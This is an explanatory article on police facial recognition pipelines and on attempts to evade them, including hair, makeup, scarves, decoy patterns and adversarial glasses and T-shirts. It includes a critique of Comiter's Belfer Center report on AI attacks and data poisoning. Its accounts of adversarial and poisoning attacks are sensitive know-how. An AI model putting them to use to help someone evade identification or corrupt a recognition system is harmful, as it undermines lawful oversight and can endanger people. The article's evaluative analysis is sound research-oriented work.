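# Evading police facial recognition: hair, disguise and adversarial attacks

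## How a police face search works

Facial recognition software compares a picture of a face with stored pictures and reports which of them seem to show the same person. Police use it to identify a face in a saved image, or to spot people they are looking for as those people walk past a camera. The software relies only on appearance, so people have tried to evade it by changing how they look. Some changes are ordinary, such as a haircut, a beard or a hat. Others are designed by computer, such as a pattern on a pair of glasses calculated to mislead the software. How well either kind hides someone's identity depends on how the search works.

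A search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown face. The software compares it with a gallery of stored photographs with names attached, which for police are often mugshots. For live cameras, police load a much smaller gallery, called a watchlist, of only the people they are looking for.

### From picture to score

The software first has to find a face. A program called a face detector scans the picture and draws a box around each face it finds, and any face it misses never reaches the later steps. Detection is hard in street video because a scene may hold no face or dozens, at different sizes and angles, according to *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE)* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government agency that tests this software. Detectors also pick up things they shouldn't. The *Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a competition built on pictures of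 people who mostly did not know about the camera, warned entrants that a detector may mistake a patch of background for a face. NIST (2021) had to remove some images from its own mugshot tests because they showed faces tattooed on skin, printed on T-shirts or hanging in frames on the wall.

The software then aligns the face. It locates landmarks such as the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, and shifts, turns and scales the picture until the eyes sit in a standard position. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) cites FaceNet, a well-known recognition network, whose accuracy rose from 98.87% to 99.63% when its developers added alignment, removing about two thirds of its errors.

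The software then cuts a small square out of the aligned picture. For ArcFace, a recognition network widely used in research, the square measures 112 by 112 pixels (Bhatta, Albiero and colleagues, 2022, *The Gender Gap in Face Recognition Accuracy Is a Hairy Problem*). It fits closely around the eyes, nose and mouth, so the network never receives most of the hair, including whatever hangs below the jaw or behind the head and the top of a tall style. This is the main reason to expect little from a haircut, but some hair lies over the face or right beside it and stays in the square. Bhatta and colleagues measured how much of the square hair filled in a large set of mugshot-style photographs, not counting beards. It was under 20% for most men and 40% to 50% for many white women, and it ranged from 10% to 50% for Black women. They also found that long hair falling over the forehead and cheeks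 shifts the network's scores.

A neural network, a program that has learned from a large number of labelled faces, turns the square into a list of numbers called an embedding. ArcFace's embeddings have 512 numbers. The training pushes embeddings of the same person close together and embeddings of different people apart. To compare two faces, a and b, the software usually takes the cosine of the angle between their embeddings:

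similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two lists, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result ranges from −1 to 1. If embeddings had two numbers instead of 512, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would give 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, almost the same direction, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) would give 0.

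A similarity score of 0.8 does not mean there is an 80% chance that the two pictures show the same person. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns against reading scores as probabilities. Vendors also use different scales, such as 0 to 1, 0 to 100 or 300 to 10,000, and the meaning of a given value can change between versions of a product.

The software scores the probe against every entry in the gallery. It can then report a match only for entries that score at or above a threshold, or it can apply no threshold and return a ranked list of the most similar entries, however weak the resemblance, for a human examiner to review. NIST calls the first kind of search "identification" and the second "investigation".

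### Two errors and one threshold

Face search software can wrongly report that images of two different people show the same person (a false match) or that two images of the same person show different people (a false non-match). Someone evading a police search is trying to cause a false non-match.

For searches of a whole gallery, NIST turns these errors into two rates. The miss rate is the share of searches for people in the gallery in which the right entry fails to score at or above the threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of searches for people not in the gallery in which any entry scores at or above it. With the same software and pictures, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Whoever runs the system therefore picks a false alarm rate they can accept, often based on how many candidates their staff have time to check. A police force that worries about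 stopping the wrong people will set a high threshold, which makes evasion easier.

Larger galleries also need a stricter threshold. According to Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 face verification results reveal wide accuracy gaps across applications*, the best algorithms miss only 0.20% of genuine mugshot pairs at a threshold that allows one false match in 100,000 comparisons. That is an excellent result for comparing one face with one photograph. At the same threshold, though, on average one search in ten of a 10,000-person gallery would return a stranger, and each search of a 12-million-person gallery would return about 120. The stricter threshold means a person in hiding can avoid a match with a smaller drop in score.

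A system also usually applies the same threshold to everyone, although scores differ between demographic groups. In one case NIST highlights, the false alarm rate for East Asian women was about 200 times the rate for European women. The test gallery held roughly three times as many East Asian women, which gives more chances for a false match but explains only a small part of the difference. In NIST's illustration, the group with more false alarms also has fewer misses. If that pattern holds in a given system, the same disguise might work for a person in one group and fail for a person in another.

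### What an evader must achieve

In a retrospective search, an investigator compares a saved image, such as a frame from a shop's camera, with a gallery of photographs after the event. NIST's typical example of a search that returns a ranked list without a minimum score is a police investigation after a crime. Lowering the score slightly isn't enough to evade this kind of search, because the evader's photograph stays on the list unless enough strangers' photographs score higher. If it stays on the list, the evader has to rely on the examiner looking at it and rejecting it. Investigators can also choose the clearest of many frames and search again with another.

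In live facial recognition, cameras scan passers-by and the software immediately compares each face with a watchlist. It needs a score threshold because nobody can inspect a list of possible matches for every pedestrian. An evader only has to stay under that threshold, but a walk past a camera produces many frames, and one good view of the face is enough for a match. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) give an example in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*, in which the software loses track of a woman named Marcia and finds her again, so one clip yields three separate searches. Her gallery photograph scores 1.626 in one search and 2.798 in another, both under the threshold of 4.0, and a stranger ranks first each time. In the remaining search her photograph scores 4.498, so NIST counts the whole clip as a success for the software.

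One-to-one checks at a gate compare a traveller with a single photograph, such as the one in a passport. Failing to match gains an evader very little, because the traveller has to try again or go to a member of staff. Getting through under another name means matching someone else's photograph. Some boarding gates instead search a short list of the flight's passengers, and NIST observes that a stowaway could board by matching any of them. Immigration offices have the opposite problem, because a person refused a visa may apply again under a new name and must avoid being matched to their old application.

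These differences affect how well a result from one setting applies to another. NIST's announcement of its latest video test, *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), lists what varies: the tolerance for false alarms, whether an examiner reviews the output, how likely the person is to be in the gallery, and the consequences of a mistake.

### Everyday changes and computed attacks

An everyday change is an alteration, such as a haircut, a beard or a hat, that isn't designed to defeat any particular software. It may or may not lower the similarity score, and the person wearing it can't tell. An adversarial attack is an input computed to make a model err. The attacker starts from the similarity formula and has a computer repeatedly adjust a pattern to move the score in the desired direction.

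A dodging attack lowers the similarity between a person and their own photograph, while an impersonation attack raises the similarity between that person and someone else's photograph. Kilany and Mahfouz consider attacks with a specific target more complicated. This makes sense geometrically, since almost any direction leads away from a person's own embedding, but only a narrow range of directions leads towards a given stranger's. Dodging is enough to avoid a watchlist match, but a person using someone else's document at a passport gate would have to impersonate its holder.

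Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems*, separate digital attacks, which alter the pixels after the camera has taken the picture, from physical ones, which alter what the camera sees. Someone in the street can use only physical attacks. A digital attacker can make changes across the entire image that are too faint for a person to notice, but printers and cameras reproduce such changes badly. Physical attackers therefore use a visible patch in one area, such as glasses, a sticker or a hat, or shine light on the face. The patch also has to work when the angle and lighting change. In a presentation attack, which is an older and simpler idea, the attacker shows the camera something false, such as a mask or a printed photograph of a face.

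Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate exactly how each change to the pattern will affect the score. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit pictures and see the results. Wang and colleagues consider white-box access often unrealistic outside the laboratory. Attackers usually get around this through transfer, which means computing the pattern on an openly available model and hoping it also works on the one in use.

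Police systems look harder still to fool. A passer-by doesn't normally have the software, can't submit test pictures to it and never sees a score, so they must rely on an attack built on another model also working on the police system, with no way to check whether it did. Wang and colleagues list strong transfer to commercial and confidential systems as an unsolved problem. They also note that researchers have mostly tested physical attacks on classic models, and the tests they list outside the laboratory involved unlocking phones and using consumer apps. A high success rate in this literature is good evidence that a model has a weakness, but much weaker evidence that the attack would work against a police camera.

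### A small example

In this example with invented numbers, a man's mugshot is in a gallery. A clear new photo of him usually has a cosine similarity of 0.70 to the mugshot. The live cameras use a threshold of 0.45, and the most similar other person in the gallery scores 0.32 against him.

| Invented case | His score | Live camera, threshold 0.45 | Ranked list, best stranger at 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
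| Usual look, clear picture | 0.70 | Alert | First |
| After a haircut | 0.64 | Alert | First |
| Haircut, dim light, head turned | 0.40 | No alert | First |
| Attack computed on this very model | 0.20 | No alert | Behind at least one stranger |
| Same attack, computed on another model | 0.52 | Alert | First |

The haircut lowers his match score by 0.06, but the score would have had to fall by more than 0.25 for him to get past the camera. Bad light and a turned head lower it more than the haircut does, though he has little control over either. Even then he escapes only the live system, because an investigator who later searches the gallery with the same dim frame will find him at the top of the list. The computed attack works against both systems when the attacker has the model, but fails against both when it is built on a different model and transferred.

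If the police raise the threshold to 0.66, the haircut alone is enough to avoid a match, and fewer innocent people set off an alert. At 0.30, the system would recognize him in dim light, but it would also match him to the stranger at 0.32, and the police would stop many other people by mistake.

### How accurate the software is now

NIST runs its Face Recognition Technology Evaluation continuously, and vendors submit new algorithms several times a year. The leading algorithms now make very few errors on good photographs. By its own account, the Japanese electronics company NEC (2026) had an error rate of 0.06% in NIST's search of 12 million people. Biometric Update's *Idemia PS face biometrics score high accuracy at scale* reports figures in the same range for a competitor, Idemia Public Security, and they show how much accuracy depends on the picture. The miss rates below are all for a single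 Idemia algorithm.

| Pictures compared | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Frontal mugshot with frontal mugshot | 0.05% |
| Visa photo with border photo | 0.13% |
| Webcam picture with mugshot | 0.55% |
| Border photo with border photo | 1.21% |
| Visa photo with kiosk photo | 4.74% |
| Profile view with mugshot | 7.50% |

The miss rate rises 150-fold from the top row to the bottom because the head is turned, and nobody in these pictures was in disguise. The miss rate also depends on the system's settings. In the 12-million-person gallery, the same algorithm missed 1.11% when NIST held false alarms to one search in a thousand. The article gives no false alarm rate for the 0.05%, so the two figures can't be compared directly. The larger one is the safer guide for a system that raises alerts without an examiner.

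Rankings shift with the type of picture too. Idemia's algorithm came first on mugshots and twenty-sixth on profile views. Singal (2026), in *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy’s multidimensionality*, reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, climbed the leaderboard for gallery searches in September 2026. One-to-one checks are also less accurate on poor pictures. Biometric Update's *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (2026) reports that the best algorithms fail on 0.20% of mugshot pairs, while on kiosk pictures one newcomer fails on 0.53% and most of its leading rivals fail on between 3.7% and 4%.

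The mugshot figures are close to a best case. NIST cautions in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) that the low error rates came mostly from excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. Police often have a good mugshot in the gallery but only a poor probe image to search with.

The closest thing to a controlled measurement for people on the move is a video test that Hom and colleagues presented, which ran 2024 algorithms on footage NIST had also used in 2015. Between the two years, the best miss rate fell from 24% to 3% in a sports arena, from 35% to 5% on an airport-style concourse, and from 26% to 1% in a public space with a mix of professional and older cameras. Each place had only 50 to 80 volunteers. The arena test also allowed 200 false alarms over about 133 hours of video, or one every 40 minutes, against a gallery of just 480 people. On television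 footage the best miss rate was still 20%, which Hom and colleagues attributed to heads turned far to the side and uncontrolled gallery pictures.

This NIST test did not cover evasion, so the volunteers were not trying to hide. Results from 2015 are badly out of date as a guide to a person's chances of going unnoticed. Distance still makes recognition harder. Using a long lens and cooperative subjects, Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even through turbulent air, but that accuracy dropped significantly from 650 metres on.

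## What the Belfer Center report found

In August 2019 the Belfer Center, which studies security policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, published Marcus Comiter's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*. Comiter, then a doctoral student in computer science at Harvard, wrote it for policymakers. He ran no experiments himself, so his technical claims depend on the studies he cites. Most of the paper concerns other uses of AI, such as content filters, military systems and self-driving cars. In the three pages on policing, he compares fooling facial recognition with the older trick of cutting or dyeing one's hair to avoid the police.

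### What counts as an attack

Comiter defines an "AI attack" as the deliberate manipulation of an AI system to make it malfunction. Under this definition, a man who shaves off his beard would count as an attacker only if he did it to evade the cameras, though the software would receive the same picture either way.

The report divides attacks into two kinds. In an input attack, the attacker changes what goes into a finished system, for example by wearing something in front of the camera. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the system while its developers are building it, usually through the data it learns from. The report gives the example of a door that should open for Alice but not for Bob. If an attacker swaps some of the training pictures labelled "Alice" for pictures of Bob, the software learns to recognise Bob as Alice and lets him in. An attacker can also tamper with the learning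 process or replace the finished model, which is a file on a computer. A passer-by can't do any of this and can only use input attacks.

He sorts input attacks along two axes. Format separates physical attacks from digital ones, and perceivability is whether a person could notice the change.

| | Physical object | Digital file |
|---|---|---|
| People can notice it | Tape on a stop sign, coloured glasses on a face | Glasses drawn onto a celebrity's photograph |
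| People can't notice it | A 3D-printed turtle with a subtle pattern that software takes for a rifle | A panda photograph with tiny changes that software labels a monkey |

An attack may work even if people can see it, because they ignore graffiti and don't suspect that odd glasses are an attack. This helps the attacker less in a retrospective search, where an examiner studies the picture closely and has time to question the glasses.

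Comiter says attackers may want to cause damage, hide something, or degrade faith in a system until its operators switch it off. A person avoiding a watchlist wants to hide. Degrading faith also threatens live facial recognition, because staff who receive false alerts all day will stop acting on them. Comiter's own example of degrading faith is a video alarm that treats stray cats as intruders.

Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected to the term "AI attack". In Boston Global Forum's *Professor Christo Wilson comments on the report by Belfer Center* (2019), he called the report "pretty decent" and the problems very real, but warned that people who search for "AI attack" won't find the research because security researchers call the subject "adversarial learning". The term is also ambiguous, since it could mean an attack carried out by an AI.

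### Why he thinks nobody can patch the flaw

Comiter argues that this flaw comes from the way machine learning works, whereas an ordinary security hole comes from a mistake, such as a faulty line of code, that a programmer can correct. A model extracts patterns from its training examples that work on similar pictures, but a small change of a kind missing from those examples can break them. Developers have a finite number of examples, so they cannot cover every alteration an attacker might invent. And because nobody fully understands what a neural network has learned, nobody can repair the weak patterns directly. Even a highly accurate model trained on clean data therefore remains open to attack.

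The argument shows that no training set can cover everything, but not that a particular person can find an alteration that works, wear it and have it fool a street camera. Comiter also hedges more than his summary suggests. He writes that the flaw "currently" has no fix, and he wants more money for research into making models harder to fool.

The experiments he cites give him some support. In *Adversarial Generative Nets* (2018), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a second network to detect attack images, and it made no mistakes on 20 people it had not seen in training. They then computed new glasses designed to fool both networks. In digital tests, every attempt to avoid recognition succeeded, though the glasses became more conspicuous. So a defence that stops one attack may fail against an attacker who knows about it, but the researchers had full access to both networks. *FoggySight*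 (2020), a paper on protecting people from facial lookup, likewise describes the weakness as fundamental and without a reliable remedy at the time.

### The law-enforcement chapter

Comiter writes that police want AI because they have more images and video than their staff can look through, and software doesn't get tired. He notes that some American police departments were already trying out Amazon's facial recognition system, which compares faces with a large mugshot database. He expects criminals to attack such systems as they spread, and likens this to a 21st-century version of cutting or dyeing one's hair.

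The comparison fits the motive but not the method. Changing one's hair was a way to fool people, such as an officer with a written description or a witness with a vague memory. Comiter offers no evidence that it fools facial recognition software, which crops out most of the hair before comparing faces.

His only experimental evidence in the chapter comes from a pair of multi-coloured glasses, which he says greatly degraded the accuracy of facial recognition. He extends the threat to airport screening, but glasses that only prevent a match would gain the wearer little at a passport gate. He also speculates about "smart silencers" that would make software for identifying guns by sound mistake one weapon for another.

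Comiter argues in the rest of the chapter that police are worse protected than the military. Most forces are small and can't build their own systems, so they buy finished products from various private companies. He doubts that these companies will deal with a new and difficult weakness when they have neglected known and easy ones. Unlike the military, a small force is also too minor a customer to insist on better security. Finally, many local forces lack the secure networks and in-house experts that would protect their data from theft or tampering.

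This is plausible, but he gives little evidence for it. He cites a 2016 cybersecurity guide to show that police computer systems are weak, and gives no figures on breaches or on what forces ask of their suppliers. His worry about stolen training data also doesn't apply well to facial recognition. A force that buys a finished product normally holds only the gallery, while the supplier holds the training data and built the model. A thief who copied the mugshots would have a large amount of personal information but not the network needed to compute an attack.

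He suggests that the Department of Homeland Security could help by unifying purchasing and security standards. Common purchasing would give small forces more bargaining power, but it could also create the "monocultures" he warns about in the next chapter, in which many organisations use the same model and one successful attack works against all of them. Common security standards would avoid that problem.

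### The stop sign and the glasses

Comiter opens with a terrorist who puts a few pieces of tape on a stop sign so that a self-driving car sees a green light, and he repeats the green light throughout the paper. In the experiment he cites, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues made software read a stop sign as a Speed Limit 45 sign (*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, 2017). Their classifiers sorted pictures of road signs, so "green light" wasn't a possible answer.

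The attack also required more than tape. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and used their full access to compute the shape and position of black and white stickers. The best design worked in every picture taken from fixed positions and in 84.8% of video frames from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour. The researchers cropped each picture by hand so that the sign sat where the classifier expected. With looser, partly random crops, the same design produced the intended misreading only 70% of the time on average.

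A real car also has to find the sign before reading it. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports in its title that software that does both withstood the attack, although Eykholt and colleagues wrote that an improved version of their method fooled one such detector. A car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign could still drive into a junction, but the experiment doesn't support the idea that a terrorist needs only electrical tape and good walking shoes.

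The claims about glasses need similar correction. The 2016 experiment behind the law-enforcement chapter was earlier work by Sharif and colleagues. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, the printed glasses fooled networks trained to recognise ten people, five from the researchers' laboratory and five celebrities. Eykholt and colleagues describe the conditions as stable, with little change in pose, distance or lighting. Each wearer needed a specially made pair, which made the software wrong about that wearer. It would still recognise everyone else as well as before.

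Later in the paper, Comiter says glasses have proved "universally successful" at degrading state-of-the-art facial recognition. He cites the 2018 paper, in which Sharif and colleagues use "universal" more narrowly, to mean that a few pairs can serve many wearers without a personal design for each. About five pairs were enough for about 90% of people to avoid recognition. This does not show whether a pair would work on every system. The researchers had full access to the networks, which could identify only 10 or 143 people. One of the four networks identified the right person only 86% of the time before anyone attacked it.

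Comiter also expects attacks to become easy for amateurs, as fake videos did once someone packaged the method in an app. But a person making a fake video can check the result and try again, while someone who wears the glasses past a police camera may learn that they failed only when an officer stops them.

### The kidnapper and the Uighur

Comiter calls these attacks "dual use", meaning that the same tool can serve good and bad ends. He imagines a kidnapper wearing the glasses at a petrol station while police search thousands of video streams for him. He also imagines a Uighur Muslim wearing them to avoid officials in Xinjiang, a region of China where the authorities use facial recognition to track Uighurs. He regards the first as a threat to public safety and the second as a protection of religious freedom, and concludes that American policy may need to treat the same act differently in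 different places. He compares the glasses to encryption and Tor, a network that hides what people do online, and wants human rights organisations to teach people about their benefits.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who invents a defence, because publishing it would protect American companies and police but also help a government that uses facial recognition to persecute people. In ordinary computer security, the dilemma is whether to reveal a flaw that others may not know about and that is usually easy to fix. With these attacks, he says, the flaw is already common knowledge but no one has a fix.

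In practice, the same glasses probably wouldn't work for both the kidnapper and the Uighur, because they face different software and neither has access to it. If the glasses fail, the Uighur may be sent to a detention camp, so a human rights group that recommended them based on a laboratory result could get people hurt. The authorities could also ban the glasses or order officers to stop anyone wearing them.

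The comparison with encryption has a related weakness. People can publish an encryption method without weakening it, because the protection depends on a secret key. But publishing a design for attack glasses gives developers of facial recognition systems examples to train on, as Sharif and colleagues mention.

Dividing good and bad uses by country is also too simple, because people in democracies have reasons to avoid identification too, including by private companies and individuals. *FoggySight* proposes altered images for this purpose, and an earlier tool called Fawkes also uses them. However, none of these objections affects his point about defences. Even if no pair of glasses works today, every government that uses facial recognition could use a published method for making it more robust.

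### The compliance programme

Comiter proposes "AI Security Compliance" programmes, modelled on the security rules for businesses that handle card payments. They would cover a system from planning to the aftermath of an attack.

Before adopting AI, an organisation would carry out a "suitability test" with five questions:

- What value does the system add?
- How easily could someone attack it?
- What damage would an attack do?
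- What would it cost not to use the system?
- Are there alternatives that don't use AI?

Organisations would use the answers to decide how much to rely on AI, from full use to use under human supervision to none. They would also apply the test to systems already in service, and regulators could be more lenient after an attack if an organisation had done the test in good faith.

Once a system is running, its operators would protect the training data and the model as carefully as passwords, for instance by encrypting them and not sharing data by default. They would also watch for people probing the system, such as a user who submits the same image a hundred times. This would be awkward in police work, because investigators have good reasons to search repeatedly with slightly different frames. Operators would prepare response plans for likely attacks and record which systems share data or a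 model, so that they know at once which other systems a theft has exposed.

Comiter wants these rules to be compulsory for government, for companies selling AI to government, and for high-risk private uses. For police, he suggests the Justice Department could make compliance a condition of its grants where necessary. This would reach only forces that want the money, and a force too small to have security staff may struggle to meet the conditions. The rule for sellers looks more promising because it would give small forces the same protection as large ones without any negotiation.

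He admits that keeping a system's data and model secret makes it harder for outsiders to check whether it treats people fairly. Because publishing them also helps attackers, he proposes letting a trusted third party do the checking. NIST's tests of vendors' algorithms already work somewhat like this.

### The five questions applied to a police face search

A police force considering two products, one that searches mugshots with a saved image and one that compares live camera footage with a watchlist, would answer Comiter's questions differently for each. Comiter doesn't work through this example.

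| Question | Search with a saved image | Live cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Value | A possible name when there is no other lead | An alert while the person is still nearby |
| Ease of attack | Harder, since a lower score may still leave the person on the ranked list | Easier, since the score only has to stay under the threshold |
| Damage | A lost lead, or a stranger under investigation | A missed suspect, or a stranger stopped in the street |
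| Cost of not using it | Staff compare photographs by eye, or nobody does | Officers have to remember the faces |
| Alternatives | Witnesses, fingerprints, phone records | More officers, or enquiries at known addresses |

Ease of attack is the hardest question to answer. Comiter tells organisations to ask whether an attacker could obtain the training data or build a similar set. Face photographs are easy to collect, so by that standard both products look vulnerable. He says that attackers can train a copy of the model on such data, and that attacks computed on the copy carry over easily to the original. Tests in *FACESEC* (2021) suggest that they do not carry over easily. The attackers in those tests had the target's own training data, which a passer-by would not have, but the stickers they computed on substitute networks prevented recognition in 0% to 6% of attempts.

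Those targets were closed-set systems, which sort every face into a fixed list of people. Police software is an open-set system, because it compares embeddings and must handle faces that aren't in the gallery. *FACESEC* found open-set systems significantly more fragile than closed-set ones when one pattern had to work for many faces. The force can therefore conclude that copying a model is a less reliable method of attack than Comiter suggests, but it can't assume its own product is safe.

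Comiter reasons that an attack on a content filter leaves a social network no worse off than if it had no filter. But a watchlist camera that misses someone can leave a police force worse off than if it had no cameras, if it has moved officers elsewhere because it trusts them. An impersonation attack can also send officers after an innocent person, which could not happen in the same way without the system.

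Given these answers, the force could reasonably use the mugshot search to generate leads if an examiner checks the results and officers find other evidence before making an arrest. The live system needs a stronger justification, and somebody should compare the faces before an officer stops anyone. Another force could answer honestly and decide differently, because the test assigns no weights to the questions and Comiter accepts that value is subjective. The test also covers only attacks, so a force could pass it and still arrest the wrong person because a blurred picture led to a false match.

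### Three claims to test

Three of Comiter's claims matter most for whether someone can escape a police match:

- Designed accessories greatly degrade the accuracy of facial recognition. The experiments he cites show this for small networks that the researchers could inspect, so the open question is whether it holds for commercial software and moving people.
- Nobody can fix the weakness. A perfect fix may well be impossible, but police need to know how much defences reduce an attacker's chances.
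- Police forces are badly placed to defend themselves. He makes a reasonable case from their size and budgets, but it needs evidence about how forces buy these systems, secure them and check their results.

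## Keeping a camera from finding the face

The glasses in Comiter's report interfere with the comparison between two faces. A person could also try to keep the detector from finding a face in the earlier step, since the software searches only for faces it has detected.

An undetected face also attracts less attention than an unidentified one. Wilber, Shmatikov and Belongie (2016) studied Facebook's software in *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* Facebook could ask a user's friends to name a face that the software had found but not recognised, but it generally didn't ask about a picture in which the software found no face. Similarly, if a police camera fails to detect a passer-by's face, officers get no alert to check.

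Avoiding detection helps much less in a retrospective search, because an investigator can see the face in the saved image even if the software missed it. Wilber and colleagues cite an experiment in which analysts copied parts of other people's faces over the hidden areas. This made the software detect a face, but it then recognised people less accurately.

### How a detector decides

For years the standard face detector was Viola-Jones, which comes with OpenCV, a free software library. It slides a small window across the picture, then repeats the scan at other sizes. Inside each window it compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, because the eyes, for example, are usually darker than the cheeks. People designed these comparisons by hand, and a training procedure selected the most useful ones.

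The detector groups the comparisons into 20 to 25 stages, called a cascade, and a window must pass every stage to count as a face. As a hypothetical example, if each of 20 independent stages passed 99.5% of faces and 50% of other windows, the cascade would keep about 90% of the faces (0.995²⁰) and about one in a million of the other windows (0.5²⁰). The design worked because the stages together reject almost all the other windows while keeping most faces. Its weakness is that a face that fails a single stage is lost, even if it would have passed all the others.

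Modern detectors are neural networks that learn their own features from labelled pictures, including faces that are turned, badly lit or partly covered. The network gives each region of an image a confidence score, and the software keeps those above a threshold. An odd-looking eye may lower the score, but the mouth, jaw and outline of the head can still keep it above the threshold. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026) names RetinaFace as a typical detector for today's recognition systems.

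An operator can lower the detection threshold to find more half-hidden faces. The software will then mistake more objects for faces, but this does little harm if few of them resemble anyone on the watchlist.

### CV Dazzle

In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey created CV Dazzle, short for "computer vision dazzle", as his master's thesis at New York University. He named it after the bold geometric patterns that navies painted on ships in the First World War to disguise their size and direction. His models wore unusual hairstyles and makeup that altered the usual pattern of light and dark on the face, which kept the Viola-Jones face detector from finding faces that people could still see.

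In *CV Dazzle*, Harvey used a program to evolve images towards the detector's ideal face, then designed looks that departed from it. He tested five looks on four versions of the detector, three for frontal faces and one for profiles. Nineteen of the 20 combinations blocked detection, all except the first look on the profile version. The tests used still photographs, posed and lit much like a passport picture, and Harvey warns that different lighting would change the results.

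DIS Magazine's *How to Hide from Machines*, which accompanied some of the early looks, reported that they also worked against the photo-tagging software of Facebook and Google's Picasa. But Harvey says on his own page that looks 1 to 5 work only against Viola-Jones, which security systems dropped between about 2013 and 2016, and that he has advised against using them since 2016. In 2020 he designed two new looks against neural networks, but his published results table covers only the first five.

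The styling stayed popular after it stopped working. According to L.A. Taco, people shared it during the George Floyd protests of 2020, and a London group called the Dazzle Club wore anti-surveillance makeup between 2019 and 2021 to protest the city's cameras. Harvey says in Communications of the ACM that the concept would need redesigning for new algorithms.

Later tests of the old looks are few and small. Wilber and colleagues uploaded a sample CV Dazzle photograph to Facebook, which detected the face. They add that Facebook missed some of these faces, but that a system that captures a person repeatedly needs only a few detections. In *Novel AI Camera Camouflage* (2024), Noever and McKee submitted a set of theatrical disguises, including CV Dazzle, to the commercial service BetaFaceAPI, which detected a face in all of them.

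Noever and McKee also report that subtler face paint can prevent detection. Their evidence is weak because they used still images, including an AI-generated portrait, and ran most of their tests on the same outdated type of detector that Harvey had defeated. They acknowledge that the paint still needs testing on modern detectors and on video.

Researchers have also made neural face detectors miss faces by altering an image's pixels, but a person in the street can't alter the camera's image. Nguyen, Fernando and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance*, conclude that hand-designed disguises mislead only simple detectors, and that fooling the best ones requires a computer-generated pattern.

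### Hats, hair and scarves

Ordinary clothing can also hide a face from a detector. Wilber and colleagues ran two collections of photographs through Facebook's detector, and the results roughly indicate how much covering this took in 2016.

| What covers the face | Photographs | Faces detected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 883 | 99.8% |
| Sunglasses | 417 | 96.4% |
| Hat | 183 | 94.5% |
| Hair hanging over the face | 33 | 90.9% |
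| Scarf over the mouth | 417 | 88.0% |
| Scarf, usually over the nose as well | 151 | 57.0% |

The hair result comes from only 33 photographs, and the detector missed three of them. Even the most effective scarves left more than half the faces detectable, and a camera takes many frames of each passer-by. If the detector missed a face in 43% of frames, and each miss were independent, the chance of missing it in ten frames in a row would be 0.43¹⁰, or about 1 in 4,600. Real frames resemble one another, so a face missed once is more likely to be missed again, but the chance of going undetected in every frame is still far lower than the miss rates in the table.

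Facebook's detector still found 94% of faces in pictures that Wilber and colleagues had darkened until people struggled to see them. However, a detected face may still be too covered to match to a person.

### Offering false faces

A person can also give the detector extra faces to find. *HyperFace* describes a pattern that Harvey designed in 2015 and that the design group Hyphen-Labs showed on a scarf at the Sundance Film Festival in 2017. Each shape in the pattern resembles the detector's ideal face more closely than a real face does. Some software keeps only the largest or highest-scoring face in a picture, so it would pick a decoy and ignore the wearer.

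A police camera watching a crowd can't work this way because it has to keep every face it finds, so it would search the wearer's face as well as the decoys. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that many people in such scarves, each printed with about 1,200 faces, could overload a system, but they cite no test of this. Harvey tested the pattern only on Viola-Jones and says it doesn't make anyone invisible to face recognition. He never sold it, because he thought it would work as camouflage only temporarily.

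### T-shirts printed with faces

A realistic photograph of a face easily fools modern detectors, even when printed on a T-shirt. To measure how well such shirts work, Ibsen, Rathgeb and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Face Recognition with T-shirts*, generated 100 faces of people who don't exist and printed each on a white T-shirt. Eight people wore the shirts, with at least two wearers per shirt, and took up eight poses in each. The resulting 1,608 pictures were all taken indoors under studio lights against a white wall.

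The researchers ran three freely available detectors, dlib, MTCNN and RetinaFace, on the pictures. On average, the detectors found the printed face more than 99% of the time in every pose, but they usually found the wearer's face as well.

| Pose | Printed face found, average of three | Real face found, average of three | Real face found by RetinaFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the camera | 100% | 100% | 100% |
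| Looking left, right, up or down | 100% | 96–98% | 100% |
| Wearing a face mask | 99.8% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Hands over the face | 99.2% | 7.6% | 11.9% |

Covering the face with the hands was the only method that reliably left the detectors with just the printed face. Masks and turned heads had a small effect, almost entirely on dlib, the weakest of the three detectors.

In a separate test, Ibsen and colleagues cropped out the printed face themselves, as if the system had already picked it, and compared it with stored pictures of the same invented person. They set the threshold so that one in a thousand comparisons between different people would match. ArcFace matched the printed face to the exact picture used on the shirt 98.9% of the time, and to other pictures of the same person 92.7% of the time. The rates for a commercial system were 99.6% and 96.7%. These rates don't show how often a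 whole system would mistake the printed face for the wearer's. Ibsen and colleagues note that a system that detects two faces might take another picture or call a member of staff.

The study was about impersonation, such as using a stolen passport at an automatic border gate. The shirt does little to help someone avoid a watchlist match, because the camera will also check the real face unless something hides it, and covering it with the hands would work just as well in a plain shirt. If the shirt showed a person on the watchlist, it could draw officers to the wearer.

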